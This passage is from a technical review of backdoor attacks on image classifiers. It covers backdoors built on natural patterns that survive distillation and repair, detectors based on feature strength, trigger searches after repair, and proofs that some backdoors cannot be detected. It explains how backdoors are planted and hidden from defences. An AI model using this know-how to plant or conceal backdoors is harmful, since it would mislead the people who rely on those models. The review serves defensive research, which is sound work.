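| Frequency pattern | 100.00% | 96.65% | 74.62% | 70.08% |

Chance is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, so distillation removed the artificial backdoors almost completely, but both natural patterns survived. The paper's summary puts their success rate after distillation above 96%, which slightly overstates some results. The spatial version succeeded 94.83% of the time in a second pair of networks, and success rates for the two versions ranged from 84.64% to 96.19% in students of other designs.

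The students also trained partly on true labels, which conflict with the teacher's outputs on images with the pattern. When Lee and colleagues reduced the teacher's share of the training objective from 70% to 50%, the spatial version's success in the second pair fell to 52.51%, while the frequency version's stayed at 94.82%.

The backdoor can pass to a student model even if the victim doesn't distill on the original data. Both versions of the backdoor worked every time in students distilled on COCO, a different collection of photographs. Success fell to zero when the distillation data came from only 50 ImageNet classes and left out the target class. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the data must support the pattern, but success would have to be zero if those students had no output for the target class.

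To check whether the backdoor shared neurons with the ordinary task, the team took the four channels that contributed most to the target class's score on triggered images and ranked their activity on clean images against that of ordinary channels. The spatial version's channels were at the 79th percentile in the teacher and the frequency version's at the 28th, compared with the 1st to 21st for the artificial triggers. When the team used the top eight channels instead, both natural patterns were above the 50th percentile and the artificial triggers were still below the 22nd.

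The natural patterns reduced the teacher's accuracy by 3.6 points in the spatial version and 2.1 points in the frequency version, probably because the teacher misclassified clean images that contained them. The attacker had relabelled 5% of the images for the spatial version and 3% for the frequency version. If the teacher classified every clean image with the pattern as the target class, it would lose 5% or 3% of its correct answers. That would lower its accuracy by 3.8 or 2.3 points, close to the measured drops.

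This suggests that a defender could test for the backdoor by counting predictions on ordinary images, without labels or knowledge of the trigger. Each of 1,000 equally common classes should receive about 0.1% of the predictions, but the target class would receive 3% to 5%. A rarer pattern would produce a smaller excess. Lee and colleagues don't report this test. Relabelling 1% of the images gave the frequency version a 99.68% success rate in a ResNet-18 teacher, with no loss of accuracy.

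### Repairing a naturally supported backdoor

The table gives attack success rates in percent after each of three repairs, with clean accuracy in brackets. The defender had 1% of the ImageNet training data for every repair except CLP, which needs no data.

| Attack and network | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet-50 | 0.7 (52.5) | 0.0 (70.2) | 0.0 (74.2) |
| Blend, ResNet-50 | 99.9 (68.4) | 99.5 (71.1) | 87.9 (66.5) |
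| Spatial, ResNet-50 | 35.2 (71.4) | 43.6 (65.5) | 0.0 (78.4) |
| Spatial, ResNet-18 | 21.6 (56.3) | 50.8 (63.3) | 0.0 (70.1) |
| Frequency, ResNet-50 | 99.8 (69.1) | 100.0 (68.3) | 99.9 (73.9) |
| Frequency, ResNet-18 | 3.0 (54.7) | 97.3 (63.7) | 97.0 (69.6) |

The frequency version resisted nearly every repair, though fine-tuning removed it from ResNet-18 while lowering accuracy by more than 13 points. But Blend, an artificial overlay, was almost as hard to remove from ResNet-50. Two further repairs, SAU and OTBR, mostly failed against the natural patterns, and they also failed against BadNets. The natural patterns differ from artificial triggers much more clearly in their ability to survive distillation than in their ability to survive repair.

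In principle, fine-tuning on correct labels should work better against this backdoor than against one with an artificial trigger, because about 380 of the defender's 12,800 images would contain the frequency pattern with labels that contradict the backdoor. This isn't enough, possibly because the attacker gives test images the exact pattern, while clean images only come close to it.

Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call the unlearning dilemma. The frequency pattern occurs mostly in certain classes, so removing the model's response to it could damage features that those classes need. They show that the pattern is concentrated this way, but they don't report accuracy for the affected classes after repair. The dilemma didn't arise for the spatial version, which is spread more evenly. CLP removed it and accuracy went up. However, they chose CLP's pruning threshold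 by looking for the best result, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that detecting a backdoor that consists of an ordinary pattern requires assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat". The resulting training set is plausible because some cats wear hats.

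Some backdoors form without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. These patterns do everything a trigger does, so a detector that flags every such pattern would also flag much of what a model has legitimately learned.

Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Clustering defences rely on poisoned images lying apart from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. If it isn't, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

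To define strength, let g(k) be the average output on images with a feature, for models whose training data include exactly k other images with it. The output here is the model's margin in favour of the image's label. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is how much one more example helps. A working backdoor must have high strength at some k, because g is low without poisoned images and high with all of them.

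The detector estimates how training images affect one another. For each of eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, the team trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. They then fitted

output on image z ≈ Σ_j w_zj,

where the sum runs over the images j in the subset, and w_zj estimates how much training on image j changes the output on image z. Poisoned images all teach the same trigger, so they raise one another's outputs. The detector looks for a group of images with unusually large effects on each other. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best-scoring group of the right size is exactly the poisoned set if the backdoor is stronger than every other feature by a wide enough margin and the linear formula is accurate enough. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so in practice they use an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

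Removing the most suspicious 10% or 20% of images and retraining worked in all eight settings. Accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Another method, which assumes poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six settings. In a seventh, where the poisoned images had correct labels, it reached only 71%.

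The assumption failed in one setting until the team used smaller subsets. With 2,500 poisoned images, a random half of the data contained about 1,250, and the backdoor already worked so well that adding another made no difference. Its measured strength was therefore close to zero, which shows that a backdoor can look weak when the attacker poisons too many images. An estimate based on this measurement separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, but using subsets of 30% raised the AUROC to 0.99.

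This detector needs the training data, so it can't help a customer who receives only a model. It also finds strong features whether or not anyone planted them. Unlike the hats and tennis balls, Lee and colleagues' attack depends on wrong labels, which may help a defender. Anyone with trusted labels for some of the same images could look for a pattern in where they disagree with the training labels.

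### Other ways into the same region

Abad and colleagues searched repaired models for other inputs that still reach the backdoor. To do this, they estimated the backdoor's direction, d, as the difference between the average activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images, scaled to length 1. They checked the estimate on a BadNets network by moving clean representations along d. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance the trigger normally moves representations, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

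They then searched for a small change to each image that raised both the target class's probability and the representation's component along d. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, after repair with BAN or NAD. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons.

| Original trigger | Original after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
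|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Other inputs still reach the target class, but it isn't clear that the backdoor is the reason. Small changes optimized for each image can push most ordinary networks towards almost any class. Abad and colleagues don't report the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, so these figures have no baseline.

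Including d in the search doesn't resolve this problem. Moving along d changes the last layer's output mainly by raising the target class's score, so d partly points towards the target class itself. At one point, Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all representations that the last layer assigns to the target class. Every classifier has such a region, and no repair could remove it without removing the class.

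They conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, because a defender needs only some input change that reaches the region, not the original trigger. This may not help much, because when they searched for any change that made the WaNet network misclassify an image, only about 1% of images ended up in the target class. A defender would have to target each class in turn, and many of those searches might succeed in a clean network too. A wider region helps only if it makes the target class easier to reach than the others, and trigger inversion already tests for that difference.

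### What the proofs of undetectability cover

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor any model so that no efficient program limited to querying it can tell it from a clean one. They proved that this holds even when the program can see all the weights and training data, but only for simple models built on random features.

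One of these models has a single hidden layer with random weights. In the clean version, each neuron's weights come from the normal distribution N(0, I). In the backdoored version, they come from

N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

so they vary slightly more along a secret direction v, most of whose entries are zero. Moving an input along v activates the backdoor. Detecting the extra variation without knowing v is a case of the sparse PCA problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve when the numbers are in the right range.

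*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to trained ResNet and vision transformer models. It replaces the random direction with one that separates two classes in the latent space. Any trained classifier has such a direction. The attacker amplifies it in the weights near the output and finds an input change that moves images along it. Like Lee and colleagues' attack, this one exploits something already present, but in the model instead of the data.

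Across 16 pairs of classes, the trigger worked an average of 93% of the time in the altered models and 53% in the originals, so much of its effect came from weaknesses the models already had. The altered ResNets lost three to five points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible.

Eggen and colleagues don't prove that the change is undetectable. The 2022 proof requires random weights and a random secret direction, and a trained network has neither. A defender could estimate the direction that separates two classes, but the researchers conjecture that no practical test could detect whether someone had amplified it, because training also produces strong variation along such directions. They assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

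Eggen and colleagues' conjecture covers only finding the change to the weights. For finding the input trigger or removing the backdoor, they have only experiments. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors, and most survived pruning, noise and limits on the size of the weights. But limiting the weights cut one backdoor's success from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% its trigger achieved in the original network. The researchers accept that fine-tuning works if it continues long enough.

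*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard. The attacker adds random noise to the weights along with the backdoor, and the proof takes the original model with only the noise added as the clean model. It shows that no efficient program can reliably distinguish the two. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy models don't arise from normal training. Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that the noise leaves every prediction unchanged, so a sound detector has to accept the noisy model as clean. In practice, a platform could refuse all models with unexplained noise, but it would also reject some harmless ones.

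For a narrower class of networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a still stronger guarantee, that even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. These networks need a fixed random first layer and later layers that do not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, instead of sending inputs to a target class.

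Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker can only poison labels. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker relies on training to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Lee and colleagues' rule also enters through labels alone, but the proof assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. It therefore covers natural images that contain the pattern, but doesn't strictly cover images an attacker alters later.

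### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable, much as washing removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove this for some tasks by making assumptions about the true labels instead of the suspect model. In the simplest case, the labels follow a linear function f, so that

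f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u)

for any u. To answer a question about x, the defender asks the model about two random inputs that add up to x. Each looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker who chose x can't make either of them contain the trigger. The model will usually be right about both, and repeating the process with other random pairs reduces the remaining error.

The method also works when the labels are close to a polynomial or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have this kind of structure, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the image classifiers that Eggen's and Choudhary's teams attacked.
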